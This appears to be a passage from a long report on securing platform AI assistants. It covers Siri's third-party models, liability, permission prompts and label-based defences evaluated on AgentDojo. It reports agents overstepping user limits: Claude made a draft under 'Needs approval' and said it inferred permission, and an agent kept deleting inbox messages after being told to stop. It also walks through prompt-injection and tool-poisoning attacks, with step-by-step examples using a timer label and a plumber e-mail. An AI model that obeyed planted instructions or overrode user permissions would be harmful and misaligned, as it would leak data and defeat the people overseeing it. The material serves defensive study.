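The ChatGPT hand-off is a finished feature, but a broader system that would let users choose among several companies' models is so far known mainly from reports and leaked code. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* relays Bloomberg's reporting that the June beta of iOS 27 contained Extensions, a framework for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Apple had switched off the framework's dedicated settings panel and App Store section, and did not mention Extensions at its developer conference.

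In September a developer known as "pdfu" found two related mechanisms in the released software. One would let Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does now; MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) calls it Model Delegation. The other would let an app replace the server model that Siri AI itself uses. Neither was open to the public at the time, according to Nicolas's *Siri-Unterbau* (2026), and Apple does not appear to have released them since. Apple's November preview for developers, described in Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026), lets apps offer Siri new actions but does not change Siri's model.

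The two mechanisms would carry very different risks. With a hand-off like today's, the outside model receives a question and returns an answer, and a bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it. A model that replaced Siri's own would presumably also receive search results from the user's mail and messages and choose which actions to run. Its resistance to planted instructions would matter as much as its privacy policy, and both would depend on which model the user chose. Apple would have to decide whether to require outside companies to offer something like PCC. They may be able to, since Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing protected servers of this kind, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published designs.

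Apple's commercial interests also affect how it presents this choice. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has complained that Apple buried the ChatGPT feature behind too many steps, and has considered legal action. A confirmation question that protects privacy also discourages people from using a competitor, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the extra steps serve the user.

### Who answers for an outside model's mistakes

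When a request passes through several companies' software, a user who is harmed may not know whom to blame, and a complaint to one company may not reach the others. For example, the iPhone can search Google for things the camera sees, and users can report harmful results to Apple. According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy*, the report goes to Google only if the user separately agrees to send it. This protects the person who complains, but the company best placed to fix the problem may never learn of it.

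The law on who is responsible for an assistant's errors is unsettled. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that builds an outside model into its assistant is in a similar position, though less so if the user knowingly picked another company's model from a menu.

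European Union countries must apply a new product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable along with the company that built the component into its product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It does not cover a leak of private information by itself, although that is one of the most likely harms from a platform assistant.

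Responsibility could reasonably be divided according to what each company controls. The outside company would answer for what its model produces, and the platform maker for the data it sends and the actions it lets the model's output trigger. If ChatGPT gives a wrong dose for a medicine, responsibility would naturally fall on OpenAI. If Siri sends the user's employer a message based on a line in ChatGPT's answer without asking the user first, the fault is at least partly Apple's, because only Apple's software could have stopped it.

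### How a tool can mislead a model

Assistants also call tools that outside developers write and often run on their own servers. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Windows has adopted. Before a model can use a tool, the orchestrator puts the tool's description in the prompt. That description is also text from an outside developer, and it can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool.

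In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a technique it called tool poisoning, using a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also included instructions for the model to read a private file on the user's computer, pass the contents along in an extra input, and not mention this to the user. The user's screen showed a simple calculator. In another demonstration, a malicious tool's description changed how the model used a legitimate e-mail tool, so that every message went to the attacker.

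Even if a tool's developer is honest, the tool's output can also carry a planted instruction, as the plumber's e-mail did. For example, a tool that looks up restaurant reviews returns whatever the reviewers wrote.

A tool can also collect data without misleading the model. A weather service needs only a place and a date, but if its developer adds an input called "context", with a note that more detail improves the forecast, a helpful model may fill it with the reason for the trip. Other tools steal data outright. In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported on an unofficial MCP connector for Postmark, a service that sends e-mail for businesses. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the sixteenth added a line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every e-mail. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because the model was working correctly.

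### What stores check

Amazon faced this problem years before language models, when it opened Alexa to "skills", small voice apps that outside developers made for things like quizzes and horoscopes. Amazon reviewed each skill before release, but in a study published in 2020, Cheng and colleagues submitted 234 skills that broke its rules, and all of them eventually passed.

A more careful review might still have failed, because a skill's code ran on its developer's server and could change after approval. In 2019, researchers at the German firm SRLabs got harmless skills approved and then altered them. One skill said goodbye but kept listening by making Alexa "read out" characters it could not pronounce. Another announced a fake security update and asked for the user's password. Many MCP tools have the same weakness today, because the developer can change a tool's description or code after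 the user has approved it.

The new stores started out with even less checking. ClawHub, the skill store for the open-source agent OpenClaw, at first accepted uploads from anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old. In early 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign. ClawHub then began scanning uploads for malware.

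Other audits give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. Hasan and colleagues (2025) scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one security weakness in 26.1%, and patterns that suggested malicious intent in 5.2%. They then tested how suspicious skills behaved, and confirmed 157 out of 98,380 skills as malicious, or about 0.16%.

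The last figure is the best evidence of deliberate harm, though it is probably an undercount, because a skill can behave well during testing. The 26.1% mostly reflects carelessness, such as a skill that requests more access than it needs, but an attacker can exploit an honest developer's mistake. A low overall rate is only mildly reassuring when one attacker can upload hundreds of skills under attractive names.

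None of these figures applies directly to Siri. Skills on the open marketplaces often include programs that run with the user's full access to the computer, whereas an iPhone app's actions run in a sandbox and the app has to pass Apple's review. Apple will not accept apps with the new custom actions until spring, so nobody knows yet how well it vets them. A reviewer can run an action's code, but the same skill text may be harmless with one model and misleading with another, or become harmful only in combination with another app's actions.

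Stores could adopt a version of PCC's software check, in which a phone refuses to send data to a server whose software differs from the published version. Assistants often call tools whose code has recently changed. A store could record a fingerprint of each tool's description and code when it reviews the tool, and the orchestrator could refuse any tool that no longer matches. Checking code on a developer's own server would require attestation, which few small developers could manage, but checking the description alone would stop some of the attacks that Invariant Labs showed. Fingerprints would not help with a tool's output, which has to change between calls for the tool to be useful.

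## Controls at the interface: identity checks, permissions and confirmations

A platform assistant treats whoever gives it a request as its user. On a phone this is usually correct, because the owner has just unlocked it. But a kitchen speaker takes requests from the whole family and the babysitter, and sometimes responds to speech from the television. Permissions and confirmations only work if the right person gives them, so the interface first has to establish who is asking.

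### Waking by mistake

An assistant with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Siri", listens all the time but should act only on what follows the word. A small model on a low-power chip scores each moment of sound for its resemblance to the wake word. When the score passes a threshold, a larger model checks the same sound again, and the assistant takes a request only if that model agrees. The maker chooses the thresholds. Low ones make the assistant wake at the wrong moments, and high ones make people repeat themselves. (In Europe, rival assistants' access to this kind of listening is in dispute.)

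In 2020, Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to popular smart speakers. The speakers woke without hearing their wake word up to about once an hour. On some models, a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to pick up a sentence or two of private conversation. Wake-word detectors have probably improved since then, but a talkative household gives them many chances to fail. In 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

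A mistaken activation can also lead an assistant to act. In 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had sent a recording of their conversation to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the device woke at a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then interpreted later speech as something like "send message". It asked aloud who should get the message and matched the background talk to a name in the contacts. It then asked whether the name was right and treated the word "right" in the conversation as confirmation, although the couple had no idea that they were talking to it.

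### Telling voices apart

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples the owner recorded during set-up. A model turns the samples into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, and does the same with each new request. If the two lists are similar enough, the assistant accepts the speaker. It can wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the owner, and raising the similarity threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Researchers usually summarize a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally likely.

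Desplanques and colleagues reported in 2020 an equal error rate of 0.87% for voice verification on clips of celebrities from online videos. At that setting, about one stranger in 115 would be accepted on the first attempt. Verification is harder in a living room because the wake word lasts about a second, the speaker may be across the room from the microphone, and the most likely impostors are siblings and children, who often sound like the owner. In 2017, a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got past a British bank's voice check on the eighth try.

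Recordings and cloned voices make voice checks even easier to fool. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own bank account with an AI-generated copy of his voice, and Google has long warned users that a similar voice or a recording may pass its check. Sugawara and colleagues noted in 2020 that some assistants compare only the wake word with the owner's voice, so anyone can speak the command that follows.

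Voice recognition is a reasonable way for a smart speaker to choose whose calendar to read out, but it is not secure enough to unlock a front door. Before unlocking a door or making a large payment, the speaker can request confirmation through the owner's phone, which can check a face or fingerprint.

Most guests have never recorded a voice sample, so an assistant can treat unknown voices as guests, who may play music and turn on lights but not hear the family's messages. Children are harder to restrict because they live in the home and learn quickly. In January 2017, a six-year-old in Texas ordered a dollhouse and several pounds of cookies through the family's Echo. When a newsreader in San Diego repeated the story on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses. Amazon lets customers require a spoken code for purchases, but a child in the home is likely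 to overhear it.

Recognizing people by voice also means keeping data about their voices, so users give up some privacy. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government complaint that it had kept children's voice recordings too long. In 2025, it told Echo owners that their devices would stop recognizing individual voices if they chose not to have recordings saved.

### A locked phone in a stranger's hand

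People can use Siri without unlocking the phone, which is convenient for tasks like setting a timer but also lets a thief or a curious colleague use it. In March 2026, six months before Siri AI came out, Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) disclosed a Siri flaw, fixed in that update, that might have let someone holding a locked device view sensitive information.

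Every App Intent has an authentication policy that determines whether it can run on a locked phone. Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* documentation lists three levels: the action can run at any time, it can require authentication, or it can require the person to unlock the device that will run it.

An action that adopts one of Apple's schemas starts at the authentication level Apple has set for that schema, based on how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can make this level stricter but not weaker. In Apple's example, the schema for deleting photos requires authentication. If a developer tries to let the action run on a locked phone, the programming tool won't build the app and shows the minimum level allowed.

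This is a good division of work. Apple can judge that deleting photos is dangerous in any app, and the developer of a diary app may know that even reading an entry should require an unlock. Neither can lower the protection that the other wants, so a developer can't weaken Apple's safeguards to make a demonstration smoother.

Custom actions, which adopt no schema, have no such minimum. According to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, intents run without authentication by default, even when the device is locked. A developer who doesn't consider the lock screen may therefore let anyone who picks up the phone run an action. This has mattered more since November, when Apple's preview began letting Siri use custom intents.

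Authentication does not stop the burglar in the plumber example, because the owner unlocked the phone and made the request. An identity check keeps out the wrong person, but this attack arrived as text in an e-mail.

### Permissions given in advance

After the assistant verifies the user's identity, the user can give permission in advance through a setting or at the moment of action by answering a prompt. Settings interrupt less, but the user has to choose them without knowing the cases they will cover.

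In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, such as booking a trip, participants picked the data they thought the task needed. They then decided whether the assistant should share each item always, this once, not this time or never. The researchers included data the task did not need in a quarter of the permission questions, and warned participants that this might happen.

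Participants shared too much far more often than too little. They shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they saw that it wasn't. People seem to care whether data is needed but often can't tell. They were more careful with data that sounded sensitive, withholding a child's name in 65.1% of requests, but they overshared vague items such as a "workspace name" 88.9% of the time.

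Participants also chose "always share" more often for entertainment (55.6%) than for finance (22.2%). Because individuals were fairly consistent, Wu and colleagues could train a model to predict their choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could spare people many prompts, but it would reproduce their mistakes and mispredict about one choice in seven.

Another approach is to let users write a few general rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, an airport trip and the evening afterwards. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. These included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

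One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | User approves everything | Model screens, user decides the rest | User sets rules first |
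|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then usually approved the action. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They set their rules before the day began, so they couldn't have known this.

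Yan calls "ask" a choice that looks like a cautious compromise but settles nothing. That seems right, although the experiment can't show that writing rules made people careless, because the third group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask" and its approval rate is therefore not strictly comparable with those of the other groups. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended, though the result held in the original sample.

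Some of the approvals were sensible. All seven actions counted as overreach because nobody had requested them, but one was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people would welcome. Between 84% and 100% of each group approved it. Without that call, the approval rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%, so people still approved many unrequested actions, including some involving lounge passes and private messages. No real money or data was at stake, so people may be more careful in real use, but they may also become less careful after seeing many prompts.

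### How Siri decides when to ask

If an assistant asks for confirmation of every action, people stop reading the requests, but if it never asks, they can't stop a mistake. Siri is designed to ask only when an action is risky, and Apple bases that decision on two kinds of information.

Siri assesses an action's risk from its fixed risk metadata and the current state of the system. Each App Intent gets this metadata, which describes its side effects, automatically from its schema. Deleting data ranks as high risk, and actions that could send private data off the phone or change something several people share can also be dangerous. After the model chooses an action, a risk evaluation component combines the metadata with the system state before the action runs. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines.

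This check runs even if the developer forgets to add it, and the model cannot skip it. Developers can also configure confirmations for particular situations, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on Apple's developer forum. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an app can declare an action's risk level itself and how it should require a second identity check before a sensitive action. The question got no answer there.

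The timer label in Apple's tea app, where a planted instruction can hide, shows why the fixed information is not enough. Setting a timer looks harmless, so its metadata alone would suggest that Siri never needs to ask. But an attack could run like this:

1. The user asks for help with a tea party. The assistant reads the calendar, which contains an invitation from a stranger with a planted instruction.
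2. Following it, the model sets a three-minute timer and writes a second instruction in the label, for example to forward the next bank message to a certain address.
3. The timer works normally. No data has left the phone, and the user has noticed nothing.
4. Later, in a new conversation, the user asks which timers are running. The assistant fetches the labels, and the attacker's text enters a prompt that contained nothing from outside until then.

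The timer's label has carried the attack from a conversation with untrusted content into one that looked clean. Apple concludes that never asking for confirmation of timers is unsafe, and uses the state of the system to decide when to ask. It does not specify what that state includes. An obvious candidate is whether the assistant has just read outside content. The assistant would then ask before setting a timer if it had just read a stranger's invitation, but would not ask when it had read nothing from outside.

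The prompt would have to show the label, though. If it reads only "Set a timer for three minutes?", any sensible user will approve it. Even with the label shown, the user would have to read it and question why a tea timer mentions a bank.

In Apple's example of data poisoning, a message meant for the user's mother goes to an attacker. This is harder to handle for a system that rates actions by their side effects, because sending a message has the same side effects whoever receives it. Siri could ask the user to confirm every message, which would annoy people who send dozens a day, or it could consider the recipient, for example by asking only about people the user has never written to.

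### What the settings promise

A prompt or setting protects the user only if the software behind it does what the wording suggests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 systems that researchers and developers have proposed for letting users control agents. They also tried out five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots with access to a Gmail account, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser. None of the five is part of an operating system, but a platform assistant could fail in the same ways.

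Researchers gave each agent a few permissions, asked it to do tasks such as drafting and sending an e-mail, changed the settings, and tried again. Then they revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent had really lost them.

Several settings did less than they appeared to. Claude offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an e-mail draft without asking, and a browser log showed that the software had marked the step as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is fairly harmless, and they had asked for one, but a user who picks "Needs approval" expects to be asked first. Users could be sure of preventing such automatic decisions only by blocking the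 tool entirely.

In Claude Cowork, users could not take back an agent's access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but a reopened session kept it. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings. The agent opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking for approval, although the ordinary chatbot needed approval for the same kind of access. Codex did better in one respect, with a visible switch for automatic review that was off by default, but the switch applied to all tools at once.

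In Michael and Roesner's view, the commercial agents go to one of two extremes, either making the user answer a stream of prompts or letting a language model decide out of sight. Many of the 21 research proposals aim for little user effort, rules in a precise mathematical form, or enforcement in ordinary code, but none fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allow.

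The paper recommends combining the three aims, proving mathematically that the enforcement code is correct, letting people revise their choices at any time, and telling users whenever a language model makes a permission decision. It also recommends that designers consider other adversaries, including the company that provides the agent and malicious users of a shared system. Malicious users are an everyday problem for a smart speaker in a family kitchen.

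The commercial products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe only their behaviour, and some of it may have changed since the summer. Still, companies can easily name their settings honestly. If "Needs approval" means that a model will decide whether approval is necessary, they can rename the setting to make that clear.

### People stop reading

Early studies of Android phones revealed problems with permission prompts. Android once listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to the list. In a separate online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In 2015, Android began asking for permissions when an app tried to use them. That year, Wijesekera and colleagues reported on 36 people who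 had spent a week carrying phones that recorded every access to protected data. When shown examples afterwards, at least 80% said they would have blocked at least one access, and overall participants wanted to block more than a third.

With AI agents the prompts come much faster. Programmers have used agents longest, so the best measurements come from coding. Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that resulted, as people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. By August the company had found that users approved 97% of the prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

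A high approval rate for permission prompts proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

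Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that model, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own computers. Still, the testers with the most practice at answering prompts were the worst at spotting a bad one, and the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the wording of the prompt made review harder because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

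People do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan just because they want something different, so the two rates don't measure the same vigilance. But a plan covers something users understand and care about, and they are asked to review it only once. Users also heeded most browser warnings about malicious sites. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that users went ahead after only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Those warnings were rare and looked alarming.

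### The prompt and the door code

If the phone asks for confirmation before it sends the plumber's message, the user can stop the theft only if the prompt shows where the code is really going and the user reads it.

Ordinary code should build the confirmation prompt from the actual call and show the recipient's address and the full message. If a misled model writes the prompt, it may describe a burglar's address as the plumber's office. "Send the door code to the plumber?" is useless because it only repeats the user's request. "Send 'The door code is 4471' to office@fastplumbing-schedule.example?" gives the user a chance to notice that the address is wrong.

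Most people would probably still miss it, because they are expecting a prompt about a door code, the code is right, and the address looks like one a plumbing firm might use. A better prompt would show what is unusual: "You have never written to this address. It comes from the text of the plumber's e-mail, which was sent from a different address." To write that, the software has to record where each input came from.

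Even this prompt fails if the burglar wrote the whole e-mail in the plumber's name. The sender's and recipient's addresses then match, and both belong to the burglar. A user who has the real plumber in their contacts may notice that the phone shows a bare address instead of a name. Someone who found the plumber online yesterday has nothing to compare the address with. On a speaker without a screen, the user would have to hear the difference.

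Nobody has measured how often people would catch this trick. In Yan's study, every prompt named the recipient, the data or the amount in plain language, and people who saw all the prompts blocked about three in five unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. The plumber's case may be harder to catch than either, because the user requested the action and only one detail is wrong.

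### What only the user knows

These results could suggest that assistants should let software decide which actions to allow, without asking the user. Yan's experiment offers some support for that. The model that screened actions for the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven.

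It would also have stopped three of the 11 actions the tasks required, and the call to the airport that nearly everyone wanted. The model could identify which actions went beyond the request, but not which of those the user would welcome. Only the user knows what they meant, and they often know things that aren't on the phone. For example, the customer may have spoken to the plumber that morning and know that he works alone and has no scheduling office.

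The user is also the only safeguard against many accidental mistakes. When OpenAI's early browser agent e-mailed the wrong person, the user who had requested the message could have spotted the error at once. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened. A simple yes-or-no prompt helps, at most, with checking that the action matches what they wanted.

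So the stronger argument is for asking less often and asking better questions. An assistant can show its plan once, before it starts, when the user is still thinking about the task. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An assistant could also turn repeated answers into narrow rules, so that someone who always approves messages to their sister stops getting prompts about her but still gets them about strangers. For a door code, the phone could ask "Who should get this?" and let the user choose from their contacts, because people can't answer that question by reflex.

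Each of these has a drawback. A plan that looks fine can go wrong if the assistant reads a malicious e-mail halfway through, so approval of the plan must not cover a recipient that appears later. Countdowns don't work for unlocking doors. A narrow rule still needs software that applies it correctly. In a separate test of software that sorts tools by their consequences, Yan found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

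### How far interface controls reach

A confirmation protects only the actions that trigger it. Siri's risk evaluation covers App Intents, and if it rates an action's risk too low, as it might for the tea timer, the action runs without confirmation. Software that controls the screen has to recognize that a tap will buy or send something before it can ask the user to confirm. Speaker recognition has a similar gap when it checks the voice that says the wake word but not the voice that gives the command.

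Asking the user to confirm an action can show what they wanted far better than any other kind of control, but only if the prompt is clear and the user reads it carefully. Confirmations become less reliable for this purpose the more often the assistant asks for them.

A misled model can skip a confirmation if the model itself is responsible for triggering it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow. A confirmation in ordinary code does not depend on the model's cooperation, because the code holds the action back until the user answers. The model can still influence what the user sees, though, if it writes the confirmation message or fills it with long, reassuring text.

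The platform maker writes most of the rules. Apple decides which schemas count as risky and sets the minimum lock-screen policy, and developers can add further protection. Users can answer the prompts but have little say in when they appear. Makers have a commercial reason to keep prompts rare, because a rival assistant that asks less will feel smarter. Users would probably favor such assistants, since people in Yan's study reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through.

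## Controls between the model and its tools

A call the model proposes has no effect until the orchestrator runs it, so ordinary code in the orchestrator can examine each call and block it. Siri's risk evaluation does this, and researchers have built stronger versions since 2025. Such code can keep an exact record of where each piece of data came from, which a person answering a prompt can't do.

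### A hook before every call

Apple lets developers who build their own agents add a checkpoint, a function called onToolCall that Apple's framework runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool starts. In the tea app, this function checks the tool's name. If the model has chosen to order tea, the function asks the user for approval and raises an error if the user declines. The tool then doesn't run, and control returns to the agent's loop. One function covers every tool the agent has.

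Developers can put any rule they like in a control between the model and its tools, such as a limit of two boxes of tea per order. But a tool call contains only the tool's name and inputs. If the model tries to message a scheduling office, the call doesn't show whether the address came from the user's contacts or from a stranger's email.

Software can also redact personal details before text reaches the model, as Apple suggests. The assistant has to send the door code, so the orchestrator could give the model a placeholder such as "code from note 12" and insert the real code only when it runs the call. The model could then send the door code without reading it, but an injected instruction could still make it send the code to a burglar.

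A checkpoint can stop more attacks if it keeps track of what the assistant has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that reads mail and fetches web pages, and an e-mail with an injected instruction to fetch a page. If the list of permitted tools is fixed, the fetch goes ahead because fetching is on the list. A stricter monitor removes fetching from the list as soon as the assistant reads untrusted mail, so it refuses the call. This breaks the lethal trifecta with very little code, but it would also make the plumber request fail.

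### One model plans, another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. It would handle the plumber request roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's words and a list of tools. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest e-mail, extracts the time of the visit, adds it to the calendar, finds the door code and sends it to the plumber.
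2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the e-mail's text under a variable name, and the planning model never receives the text itself.
3. To get the time of the visit, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which returns a date and an hour.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from. Before each call, it checks those records against a policy.

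The attacker's hidden line reaches only the second model, which can't call any tools. The planning model wrote the program before the second model read the e-mail, so the e-mail can't add a step that unlocks the door.

The e-mail can still supply a bad value. If the program takes the plumber's address from it, the code goes to the burglar even though every step is correct. Apple calls this data poisoning, and it is why the interpreter has to track where values came from.

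### The label rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does this tracking with labels. Each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lower trust and the greater secrecy of the two. The symbol for this operation is ⊔:

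- trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted
- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- {Ana, Ben, Cleo} ⊔ {Ben, Cleo, Dan} = {Ben, Cleo}

In the last line, Ana could read only one of the documents and Dan only the other. Ben and Cleo could read both, so only they may read a summary of the two.

The same rule applies to a model's output. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, so the answer takes the combined label of everything in the prompt. If the planning model reads one e-mail from a stranger, everything it proposes afterwards is untrusted. FIDES avoids this by giving the planning model only a variable name when a tool returns something less trusted than the prompt. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model extract something from it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also open the variable, but its later calls then count as untrusted.

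Before each call, code compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the condition as ℓ ⊑ π for the decision to call the tool and for each of its inputs. Here ℓ is the actual label, π is the limit that the policy sets, and ⊑ means "at least as trusted and no more secret". They use two policies for tools that send data out, and a call has to satisfy one of them:

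- Trusted action: the decision to make the call, and every input that the policy marks as sensitive, must be trusted.
- Permitted flow: every recipient must already have the right to read the data.

### The door code, with labels

In the plumber example, the values might have these labels:

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Door code in the note | Trusted | The user |
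| Plumber's address in Contacts | Trusted | The user |
| Text of the e-mail | Untrusted | The user and the sender |

Suppose the program takes the address from Contacts. The decision to send came from a prompt that contained only the user's request and some variable names, so it is trusted. The address and the code are trusted too:

trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

The call fails the permitted-flow policy because the plumber is not on the list of people who may read the note. It still runs because it satisfies the trusted-action policy, and it needs to satisfy only one of the two. Costa and colleagues reason that when a trusted request releases a secret, the user can be assumed to have intended the release.

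Now suppose the program takes the address from the e-mail. The second model reads the text, follows the hidden line and returns the burglar's address. That address came from untrusted text:

trusted ⊔ untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

The call violates the trusted-action policy. It also violates the permitted-flow policy, because only the user may read the code. The orchestrator refuses the call or asks the user, and it can use the label to explain that the address came from the text of an e-mail.

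The check didn't need to recognize an attack, so a burglar could rewrite the e-mail 200 times and get the same result each time. An honest plumber with a real scheduling office would also get that result.

The address in the e-mail's sender line is a harder case. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can verify sender addresses, so a designer could label them as trusted. But a burglar who writes from a newly registered domain passes that verification, because the mail did come from that domain. If "trusted" means only that the address is authentic, the assistant sends the door code to the burglar. To prevent this, "trusted" would have to mean that the user knows the address.

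The calendar entry can go ahead with a date from the e-mail, because a policy can require a trusted decision to create the entry while accepting an untrusted date. FIDES keeps the security label on what a tool writes, so the entry would still be untrusted when the assistant read it the following week. The same approach would fix the problem with the tea timer, whose name carried an attack into a later conversation. But the clock app would have to store the security label with the timer, and existing apps have no place for it.

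### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office with mail and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The attacker's instruction appears in data that an outsider could have written. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account, because a model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection.

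Costa and colleagues ran a later version of the benchmark with GPT-4o. The attacker knew the names of the agent's tools.

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and policy checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| All tool results hidden, no checks | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 0 |
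| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The percentages are for tasks without an attack. Another defence, in which a model removed the tools it classed as unnecessary for the task, let through 20 attacks.

Policy checks stopped every attack, but an ordinary agent with those checks could finish only a fifth of the Slack tasks, because nearly everything it read made its later calls untrusted. FIDES, which hides data in variables, recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, solving 68% of the travel tasks and on average 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks.

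The zeros exclude some cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including three against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and ruled them out because either the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link, or the attack only changed some text. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, which the design guarantees if the labels are right. The table is better evidence of that guarantee's drawbacks.

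### Fewer questions for the user

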